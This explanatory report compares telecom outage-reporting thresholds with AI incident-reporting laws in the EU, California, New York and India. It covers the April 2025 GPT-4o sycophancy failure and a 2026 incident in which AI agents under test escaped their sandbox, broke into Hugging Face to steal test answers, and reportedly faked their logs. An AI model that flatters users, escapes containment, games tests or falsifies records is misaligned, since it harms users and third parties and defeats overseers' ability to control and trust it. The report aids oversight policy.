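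To find failures, someone must judge the model's replies. The psychiatrists and psychologists OpenAI asked to do this agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Test results also do not show how often a model fails in real use. OpenAI's newest model at the time gave acceptable replies in 92 percent of a set of difficult mental health conversations. The company had selected these conversations because models were likely to handle them badly, so the 8 percent failure rate cannot be applied to all mental health conversations.

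In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came close to applying the formula to real data. They used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. They found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076 percent of the conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. They calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. They also found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of the conversations, which would be 48,000 a day at the same scale.

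The second figure is probably too low, since people who act on bad advice may never return to the chatbot to mention it. Dividing one percentage by the other also wouldn't give the share of failures that caused harm, because the researchers looked for actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones. And holding a false belief is not necessarily a serious harm as a reporting law would define it.

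More than 95 percent of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but a difference of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one and so change whether it counts. The rates also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Two companies with the same number of conversations could therefore have quite different numbers of failures, so a regulator would probably need separate rates for different uses.

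### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

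The dates of this failure were unusually clear by AI standards, although the release and the withdrawal each took about a day. The number of people exposed is less certain. OpenAI's first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. This is an upper limit, since some of them may have used other models or not used ChatGPT on those days. If all of them had been exposed for four days, the update would have scored 2.88 trillion user-minutes, 3.2 million times the telecom threshold.

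OpenAI published no failure rate and no count of people harmed. Serious harm to one user in 100 million would mean at most 5 people, while one in 100,000 would mean up to 5,000. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good outage postmortem, the review that engineers write after a failure. The account explains in detail how the mistake happened, but readers can't use it to work out how much damage the update did.

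OpenAI's own measurements would not have triggered a report before the release. Its standard test results generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user response and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

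One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so training on their ratings can make a model more sycophantic. The same preference makes ratings a poor way to detect the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A regulator relying on user satisfaction might have mistaken the April update for an improvement.

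People could tell that OpenAI had withdrawn the update without estimating any harm. A regulator could require a report whenever a developer withdraws a version because of how it behaves. This rule would be simple to apply, but it might make some developers slower to withdraw a bad version.

### Harms with no single moment of failure

Diffuse harm is spread over many people in small or hard-to-trace amounts, and there is often no faulty update to withdraw. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* how such cases are difficult even for the database's editors to catalog. One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when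 the harm ended, because the accusations put families under severe financial strain and many children went into foster care. The editors could record one incident for the whole scandal or a separate one for each family.

Bias can be invisible in any single case. Suppose an AI hiring tool selects 20 percent of men and 18 percent of equally qualified women. If 100,000 women apply, the tool wrongly rejects about 2,000 of them. None of them can tell, since the tool also rejects 80 percent of men. An employer with 200 applicants of each sex would expect to select 40 men and 36 women, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 20,000 applicants of each sex, the expected numbers would be 4,000 and 3,600, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The developer could find the bias only by collecting results from many employers, some of which may not record applicants' sex.

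Even then, the developer could dispute the cause by arguing that the women were less qualified in some way the records don't show. The cause may also be unclear when people become dependent on chatbots. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of them may have become isolated because they used it so much, and others may have used it so much because they were already isolated. Dependence also tends to build up gradually, so a company may be unable to say what day it began.

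Misinformation is also hard to count. Paeth and colleagues found that disinformation campaigns contain many separate harmful events, but news reports often merge them into one continuing story without the details needed to tell them apart. The AI Incident Database proposed a category of "variants" for failures that involve the same cause and system as an incident already on record and a similar harm. This saves editors from writing thousands of almost identical entries, but someone still has to find the cases.

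The user-minute formula can't measure any of these harms, and the exposure formula works only if someone can recognize a failure when it happens. A regulator has to collect other kinds of information to learn about diffuse harm.

### Regular reports on rates of harm

A company could report every few months on how often certain problems occur, instead of reporting each event. It would check a random sample of conversations, or compare outcomes for different groups, and give the regulator the rates and their margins of error. OpenAI's mental health estimates and the Claude study are voluntary versions of this. For the hiring tool, the regulator could ask many employers for selection rates by sex and combine the figures.

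With regular reports, nobody has to decide when an incident began, but the company has to measure the right things. Before April 2025, OpenAI's routine tests would have provided no data on sycophancy for such a report. Definitions also change. OpenAI warned that its later figures may not be directly comparable with its earlier ones because its methods are still developing. Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they studied conversations that users had given feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for harm seemed to become more common, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started giving feedback.

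Sampling also misses rare events. Suppose a severe harm occurs in one in every 10 million conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such cases, yet a random sample of 1.5 million conversations would have an 86 percent chance of containing none. Regular reports therefore work better for common, mild harms, and a regulator would still need individual reports of rare, severe events.

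Checking conversations also requires storing them, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. The researchers who studied Claude used a tool that grouped conversations and summarized them without showing what any one person had written. This protected users' privacy but limited the study to single conversations, so the researchers could not follow a person whose dependence grew over months. Sidhu and colleagues caution that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies remove names or combine records.

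### Surveillance methods from public health

Public health agencies have long tracked diseases with incomplete information. Many sick people never see a doctor, test results arrive late, and news coverage can prompt more people to get tested. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the agencies' methods to AI. They point out that the number of reported incidents depends on how often a system causes harm, how much people use it, and how likely they are to notice and report the harm. If reports rise from 40 to 120 in a year while use doubles and people become 50 percent more likely to report, the system is no more dangerous than before.

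Their method corrects the number of reports by estimating how many recent incidents nobody has reported yet, dividing the total by a measure of use, and adjusting for media attention with Google search data. The corrected number helps place each type of harm in one of six phases, which run from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. A regulator might watch a rare harm closely and require audits for a fast-growing one.

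The researchers tested this on self-driving cars, for which California has unusually good data. Companies that test on the state's public roads must report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven. The AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on media reports, held only 75 incidents from more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. The researchers concluded that statistical models alone could not reliably identify the phase. They recommend that a panel of experts decide, using the models as one source of evidence.

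Self-driving cars are close to the best case for this method, because a collision happens at a definite time and place and someone usually notices it. The second test, on fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), was harder because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make. The researchers estimated use from how many programmers had starred eight deepfake software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a very indirect measure of attempted fraud. For bias or dependence, a regulator might lack both a good measure of use and a reliable supply of reports.

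A panel of experts can weigh evidence that a formula would ignore, but a company can't predict the panel's decision, so it can't use that decision to tell whether it must report an event. The panel's decisions seem more useful for showing a regulator which kinds of harm need stricter rules. The panel would also need to be careful. The researchers describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud a "default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* presented this in a headline as a study's finding.

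### Reports from users and researchers

The people who suffer a harm may be the only ones who know about it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine US industries and argues for collecting reports from many kinds of people when no one group has all the information. Its main example is pesticides, which can harm farm workers and people who eat the crops much later. Workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and state governments all help report the harm. A poison control center can notice that several callers have the same symptoms even if none of them knows about the others.

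An AI regulator could copy this by taking reports from patients, doctors, teachers and independent researchers as well as developers. MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines, is one model, since it has different forms for different kinds of reporters. China already requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to give users a way to report problems. A regulator could also ask companies how many complaints they receive.

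User reports have already worked for some AI faults, including those in Claude Code. Programmers used the assistant every day and could check whether its code ran, so they noticed that it had become worse. Users are less likely to notice flattery, and rejected job applicants can't compare their applications with those of the people who were hired. For these harms, outside researchers can help by sending a system many test cases that differ in only one respect, such as the sex of a job applicant. They can find bias this way, but they need the company's data to tell how many real people it affected.

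Existing public databases cannot adequately replace an official system. Wei and Heim found that they lack support from industry and government, and often lack the details engineers would need to prevent another failure. An official system would have problems too, including duplicate reports, false reports and surges after news stories. A count of complaints would therefore be a poor threshold, though a sudden cluster of similar complaints could be a good reason to ask the developer for its data.

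### Models that run without their developer

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer can't see the conversations, so it can't estimate exposures or failure rates. Download counts are a poor measure of use because one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people.

AI can also cause harm in ways other than giving bad advice. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this work to argue that New York's RAISE Act doesn't let the state effectively monitor open models or agents. The paper recommends collecting reports from the whole deployment supply chain, which might include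 companies that host a model, build products on it or use those products.

Telecom rules offer a partial precedent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) exempts equipment makers from outage reporting if they don't maintain or provide networks or services that communications companies use. The company that runs the network has to report, even when someone else's equipment caused the outage. A similar rule for AI would require whoever runs a downloaded model to report. A hospital that ran one for its patients could count their conversations, look for harm, and tell the developer about faults that might affect other users.

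The FCC can identify the professional operators of telephone networks, but anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model. Small operators may not know that they have a duty to report, and a criminal who uses a model to attack other people's computers will not report it. In those cases the regulator would have to rely on victims and security researchers, who may be able to describe the damage without knowing which model caused it or whether AI was involved.

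## Triggers based on the kind of event

Telephone regulators can't rely on user-minutes alone for emergency calls, because an outage that blocks only ten calls may stop someone from reporting a house fire. The FCC therefore has a second set of triggers based on what failed. AI laws rely almost entirely on triggers of this kind.

### Emergency and crisis calls

A 911 call usually goes from the caller's switch to a selective router, which directs it to the right 911 center. In 2004 the FCC adopted triggers for failures at each of these three points, and a fourth for the loss of data about the caller. All four require an outage of at least 30 minutes.

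| What has failed | Must the outage also reach 900,000 user-minutes? |
|---|---|
| The connection to one or more 911 centers, with no way to reroute all callers | Yes |
| A selective router's ability to process 911 calls | No |
| A telephone switch's connection to 911 | Yes |
| The data that give the center a caller's number and location | Yes |

Most of the 911 triggers therefore still depend on size. If a switch serving 5,000 telephone users loses its connection to 911, the company has to report the outage only once it has lasted three hours. If the router stops processing 911 calls, the company has to report after 30 minutes, however few people live in the area. The stricter rule for routers makes sense because many switches may depend on one router.

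BellSouth suggested that the router trigger refer to the loss of 911 call processing, not of all call processing, so a company can't avoid reporting just because the router still does other work. The trigger for caller data came from the National Emergency Number Association. A caller who is choking may be unable to give an address, and the FCC found that these data had already made the difference between life and death in calls that connected.

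A telephone company can't always tell whether a 911 center received its calls. The FCC therefore excluded failures on the center's own premises and asked companies to report only failures that could stop them from delivering calls. But it refused to limit the triggers to faults in a company's own network, because it wanted to learn how a failure in one network affects others.

The current Code of Federal Regulations adds a trigger for 988, the US suicide and crisis line. For both 911 and 988, the company must warn the affected facility as well as the FCC. The warning covers the affected area, the likely effect on calls and the expected repair time, so that call-takers can prepare.

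### Deciding what belongs on the list

The FCC also has triggers for outages at important places, including airports. Its original proposal in 2004 would have covered every airport in the United States, of which there were more than 19,000. Most were landing areas closed to the general public, and only 5,314 were open to it. The FCC ended up with 806:

- 422 primary airports, which each board more than 10,000 passengers a year
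- 124 smaller airports with scheduled passenger service
- 260 reliever airports, which take traffic from congested hubs

It left out 2,558 general aviation airports, which have no scheduled service. The categories come from a plan that the Federal Aviation Administration already publishes. The FCC uses an edition issued at least a year before the outage, so a company can find out in advance which airports count. Satellite and wireless companies are exempt from the airport trigger because the critical lines serving airports are landlines.

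In 2016 the FCC narrowed the trigger again, to outages that affect critical airport communications. A loss of phone service in an airport shop would presumably no longer have to be reported.

The FCC's old trigger for fires had a different weakness, because major fires generally put enough customers out of service to meet the general threshold anyway. The trigger was based on a cause of failure rather than on the loss of a service such as 911. A trigger based on a cause adds little if the regulator already receives reports of the serious effects.

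### The Optus emergency call failure

On September 18, 2025, many customers of Optus, an Australian telephone company, could not reach Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. The failure followed a network upgrade after midnight. A review by business executive Kerry Schott, reported by RNZ (2025), found that Optus had given its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and that Nokia had chosen a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls went through by another route, but emergency calls failed. The outage lasted almost 14 hours and affected 605 callers.

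The review released by Optus's board identified at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia staff. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) linked two deaths to the failed calls. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement* had reported three.

If only the callers count, the outage comes to about 508,000 user-minutes, a little over half the FCC's general threshold. Even that is generous, because it counts each caller for the full 14 hours, far longer than anyone would spend trying to call an ambulance. The FCC's 911 triggers would have worked better because they count everyone who could have needed to call. The failure affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales, so it seems almost certain that it cut off at least 30,000 users from emergency service. If it did, it would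 have been reportable after 30 minutes under the American rules.

A threshold based on failed calls would also have relied on a badly wrong estimate. Optus told the department about the problem at 2:45 p.m. Seven minutes later, it said the problem was over and might have affected up to ten calls. The department learned the full scale at about 3:30 p.m. the next day, first from the telecom regulator and then from Optus. The true number of callers was about 60 times the first estimate of calls.

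Australian telecom companies already had to report significant network outages. According to Critical Comms' *Optus under investigation following Triple Zero failure*, they must notify Telstra, which runs the emergency call service, as soon as possible, and also inform the regulator and other bodies. But a company must first realize that it has a significant outage, which may be harder when most calls still connect.

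The backup seems to have had a similar weakness. A phone that loses its own network is supposed to "camp on" to another company's network to make emergency calls. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that Sarah Hanson-Young, who chaired a Senate inquiry, said camp-on had also failed and calls were taking 40 to 60 seconds to connect. One possible reason is that a phone still receiving a signal from its own network may not look for another network.

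Ministers, officials and telecom companies rehearsed their response to an outage in Canberra on October 20, 2025. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect* (2025) lists coordination, alternative ways to call and the effects on vulnerable people among the subjects they covered. In July 2026 the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), took Optus to court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of Optus's duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. This number may be higher than 605 because some people called more than once. The court has to decide whether the allegations are true.

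An AI service could fail in a similar way. Suppose a faulty update turns off the filter that stops a chatbot from helping people make weapons. The chatbot would still answer quickly, and ordinary monitors would show nothing wrong. A regulator could treat the loss of the filter like the loss of 911 call processing and require a report after 30 minutes, even if no one had asked about weapons.

### What the EU makes reportable

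The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

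Article 73 of the EU AI Act has required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities since August 2, 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). The duty may have little practical effect until the postponed requirements for these systems begin. In September 2025 the European Commission began consulting on draft guidance. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* says the draft clarifies when an event counts as serious.

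Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough or widely used enough to cause large-scale harm. These providers must report serious incidents and any corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets out the details. A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model also reports incidents involving that system to the AI Office.

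Qualifying events are harder to identify under this second duty. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The definition also refers to AI systems, but the duty falls on providers of models. A model may cause harm through many different products, or before anyone outside the company can use it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

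### What California and New York make reportable

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
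- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from information people could easily have found elsewhere, and it doesn't count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

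Large developers in California, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four categories. It requires developers to report once they know enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if they haven't confirmed it. California's deadline instead runs from the discovery of the incident.

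An earlier New York State Senate bill had a broader trigger. It covered certain kinds of "safety incidents" that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how the changes brought several of New York's definitions into line with California's. This makes compliance simpler for companies operating in both states, but New York lost a trigger that could have produced earlier warnings.

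### Harm, severity and cause

The AI triggers generally require much more than the FCC's trigger for a failed 911 router.

| Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | How severe? | What must have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 router failure | No | 30 minutes without 911 call processing | Any fault, including one in another network |
| EU serious incident | Yes, or a breach of rights obligations | Usually "serious" | The AI system, directly or indirectly |
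| State laws: access to weights, or loss of control | Yes | One death or bodily injury | The access or the loss of control |
| State laws: catastrophic risk | Yes | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The model, by contributing materially |
| State laws: deception | No | Materially increased catastrophic risk | The model's deception of its developer |

A report required only after harm occurs can come too late to serve as a warning. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights in March and use them in an attack that kills someone in November. The state could do most to prevent the death in the months between, but under the first category in the state laws, the developer has to report the theft only after the death, and only if it learns that the stolen model played a part.

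Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, make the same criticism. A developer may see the theft but not its consequences, which happen outside its systems, and the people who see the consequences may not know about the theft. They quote a version of California's first category that also includes property damage, which comes from the law's whistleblower provisions. The definition for reporting to the state is narrower and requires death or bodily injury.

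The state laws' severity requirements are also uneven. If the loss of control of a model injures one person, the incident is reportable. If a chatbot persuades 40 people to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the incident probably isn't reportable, because nobody has lost control of the model and fewer than 51 people are hurt. Even 400 victims might not be enough, since bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the EU definition, one death could be enough if the Act's reporting duties cover the system or model.

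But the EU's wording is harder to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer has no measurable standard for "serious harm" to health. For fundamental rights, it would have to identify every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data. California's figures are much clearer, but they leave out many moderately severe incidents. The paper's example is a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's rules for financial companies as a middle course. Those rules use several measures, including the share of customers affected, the duration and the financial loss.

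Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, object to another part of the EU definition, which requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible. If an AI system slowed a telephone network for weeks but engineers could restore it, the disruption might not qualify. Most telephone outages would not meet this requirement, since companies eventually repair them.

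The causal link is the hardest of the three requirements to check. A company can confirm that a 911 router has failed without knowing why, but to identify a serious incident it has to connect a harm to an AI system. If a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice, the developer might argue that the illness was the cause. The phrase "directly or indirectly" in the EU definition makes this argument harder to make. So does New York's "reasonable belief" standard, which allows a company to report before it finishes investigating. Under California's deception category, a company doesn't have to trace an injury, but it still has to judge whether the model's behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

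### Criteria for escalating AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues propose their own criteria for deciding which AI incidents governments should handle together. The assessor asks eight questions in order, starting with whether AI was a cause and whether an existing exemption, such as one for military systems, applies. An incident that passes both checks goes straight to "escalate" if it involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen model weights, or the developer's loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed.

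For other incidents, the assessor checks whether earlier ones share the same root cause and, if so, treats them as a group. The assessor also considers the type and severity of the harm, whether it could spread across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems share. The assessor then labels each incident "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help), or "discard".

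The rule for immediate escalation follows a public health precedent. The World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox, because waiting for more cases would waste time. The researchers would limit immediate escalation to events that meet three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The theft of model weights seems to fit well, because it is a definite event that the developer can confirm and its eventual effects are hard to trace.

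The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code, because the attack was severe and AI's part in it was identifiable. The researchers discarded OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause the harm.

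Grouping mattered most for sexualized deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. At the peak, users made about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour. The researchers judged that a single image might score two or three on a five-level severity scale, while all the images together would reach four or five.

The researchers escalated the deepfake case, and a second case about psychological harm from chatbots, after grouping many small harms together. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached level four in any single category. Both scored three in several categories, and the scale provides no way to combine those scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to depend on the assessors' judgment that the total harm was severe. The researchers acknowledge that another team might decide differently.

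The test also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce, because the researchers chose ten incidents that were already notable, whereas a regulator would have to apply the criteria to thousands of ordinary complaints. The evidence for the psychological harm case is also weak. It relies largely on OpenAI's estimates of users' mental state, which don't count the model's failures.

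For harms that have no definite start or end, Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on an unusual rise in the rate of harm. Banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance, and AI developers could similarly track a harm's rate and report when it rises unusually. They would first need common definitions of each harm, then continuous monitoring, and finally an agreed limit. Such a trigger would give a regulator a way to act on the regular rate reports discussed earlier.

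A limit based only on change could miss a serious harm that stays constant. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and seriously misleads someone in one of every 10,000. That is 1,000 people a day, but if the rate stayed level, it would never trigger a report. The proposal also allows fixed limits for particular harms, and a regulator would probably need both kinds. The researchers argue that the same output can do more harm to a vulnerable person, so a regulator might also set lower limits for children or people with psychosis. Telecom rules similarly treat a lost 911 call more seriously than other lost calls.

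### AI failures in Indian telecom law

India has no general AI law, and its telephone companies are quickly adding AI to their networks. Agarwal and Nene examine what these companies already have to report. India's general cybersecurity rules cover events such as unauthorized access and denial of service, and its 2024 telecom rules cover events that pose a real or potential risk to telecom cybersecurity. Its data protection law covers breaches of personal data.

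The telecom rules are broader than the main AI laws in one respect, because a potential risk is enough to require a report. But the risk has to be to security. If an AI system that manages traffic gives slower service to one group of customers, nobody has broken into the network or exposed any data, so the company probably doesn't have to report it. The same is true if a model's predictions slowly get worse as conditions change and calls start to drop more often. Agarwal and Nene accept that the cybersecurity rules cover a complete network failure caused by AI. The gap is mainly in poor or unfair service, which the FCC also left largely uncovered when it limited VoIP reports to complete loss of service.

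Their account of the law is persuasive, but they give less evidence of how often these failures happen. Most of their examples are plausible hypotheticals, such as an AI system scheduling a network reboot at the busiest time of day. They explain that companies are reluctant to disclose such failures, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. A reporting requirement could provide the missing evidence.

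They propose that Indian law define a "telecommunications AI incident" as any event involving AI in a network that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- disrupted, degraded or manipulated service
- unauthorized access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
- harm to people, property or the environment

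This definition would cover the biased traffic system, but "unpredictable outcomes" could also include almost any mistake by a model, and the definition has no minimum size or duration. Agarwal and Nene recommend mandatory reports only for high-risk AI failures, so the rules would need a further test to identify those failures.

Defining the event by its cause also has drawbacks. Poor service harms customers just as much when ordinary software causes it, and a company would have to establish that AI was involved before it knew whether to report. India could instead require companies to report serious degradation or unequal service whatever the cause, and to say whether AI played a part. That would avoid the problem with the FCC's old fire rule, although regulators would still have to decide how bad service must be before a company has to report it.

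## Near misses and the AI incidents of 2026

Most of the FCC's triggers apply when a failure could have left people without service. The agency also requires reports of one kind of failure that cuts nobody off, the simplex event, in which a high-capacity line loses one path and its traffic continues on another.

### When a backup path fails

Customers don't notice a simplex event, but it leaves the line without a backup. Suppose a line has two paths, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are unrelated, both paths will fail on the same day about once in a million days. After one path has failed, the daily chance of an outage rises to 1 in 1,000. A company that takes two days to repair the path has about a 0.2 percent chance of an outage during the repair, and a company that takes five days has about a 0.5 percent chance.

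Until 2016, companies had to report a simplex event only if it lasted at least five days. The FCC had expected them to follow good practice and finish most repairs within that time, but the number of reports rose, which suggested to the agency that many repairs were taking longer. The agency proposed shortening the period to 48 hours.

Most companies that commented opposed the change. They argued that bad weather, dangerous conditions or complicated repairs would often make 48 hours impossible, and that the extra reports would cost money without much benefit. Some wanted the FCC to stop collecting simplex reports altogether. Verizon preferred to keep the five days, but told the agency that three would suit its technicians' schedules better than two. The proposal in the Federal Register estimated that the change would cost the industry $163,200 a year, or about 1,020 extra reports at the agency's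 usual estimate of $160 each.

The objection about weather is weaker than it looks, because a company that missed the 48 hours would only have had to file a report. But the FCC wanted the shorter period to make companies repair lines sooner, so companies had some reason to see it as a repair deadline. The agency settled on four days. That is still lenient compared with the rule for complete failures, which requires a company to report the loss of a single OC3 line after about 11 hours.

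Other near misses in telephone networks go unreported. A company doesn't have to report a failed path if it repairs the path within the four days. In 2016, the FCC decided that a company must report an outage when at least 80 percent of its lines to a 911 center can't deliver calls properly and the outage also reaches the general threshold. But the company doesn't have to report, however many lines it has lost, if the remaining lines can carry every call along with the caller's number and location.

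A 2011 failure suggests what the FCC may be missing. On January 26, during a snow and ice storm around Washington, D.C., about 10,000 wireless 911 calls failed to reach emergency centers in two Maryland counties. The company involved did not report the failure. The FCC later traced it to a timing fault. Equipment at a center was sometimes slow to detect that a line had become free, so the router tried another line, and after a second failed attempt it stopped using the first one. In heavy traffic, the fault could spread to every line. On a quiet day, it would probably have disabled only a few, and callers would have got through on the others. Because the same type of line was common in 911 networks, a report of such a minor failure from any company might have warned the rest, but the 2016 rule wouldn't require one.

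### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known AI incident of 2026 began when OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. AI agents running on the models got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

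Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before the public knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later. According to KQED (2026), Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours, and it was unclear at the time whether the agents had taken customer data.

Whether this was a near miss depends on which harm a rule covers. Hugging Face suffered a real break-in, but under a law about deaths and billion-dollar losses, the incident was at most a near miss.

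California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

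The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the law's deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. They also thought the exemption for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But the category also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and they doubted that the breach showed one, since it fell far short of mass injury or enormous property damage.

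They wrote this in July, when it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR, a nonprofit that investigated the breach, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The finding makes deception much easier to argue, but it came about two weeks after Snow testified. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this kind of problem. Under the law, a developer can't tell whether it has to report an event until it knows whether the event was deceptive and how much risk it revealed, but reporting is partly meant to find those things out.

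The New York and Illinois laws won't fix this, because they use essentially the same definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover an agent that left its sandbox and moved around the internet without attacking anyone, even if the developer did not know where it was.

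### The European response

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to notify the office. The breach caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious property damage, and it doesn't clearly fit the other harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Guidelines from the European Commission count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch consider this breach reportable but think future incidents may not be.

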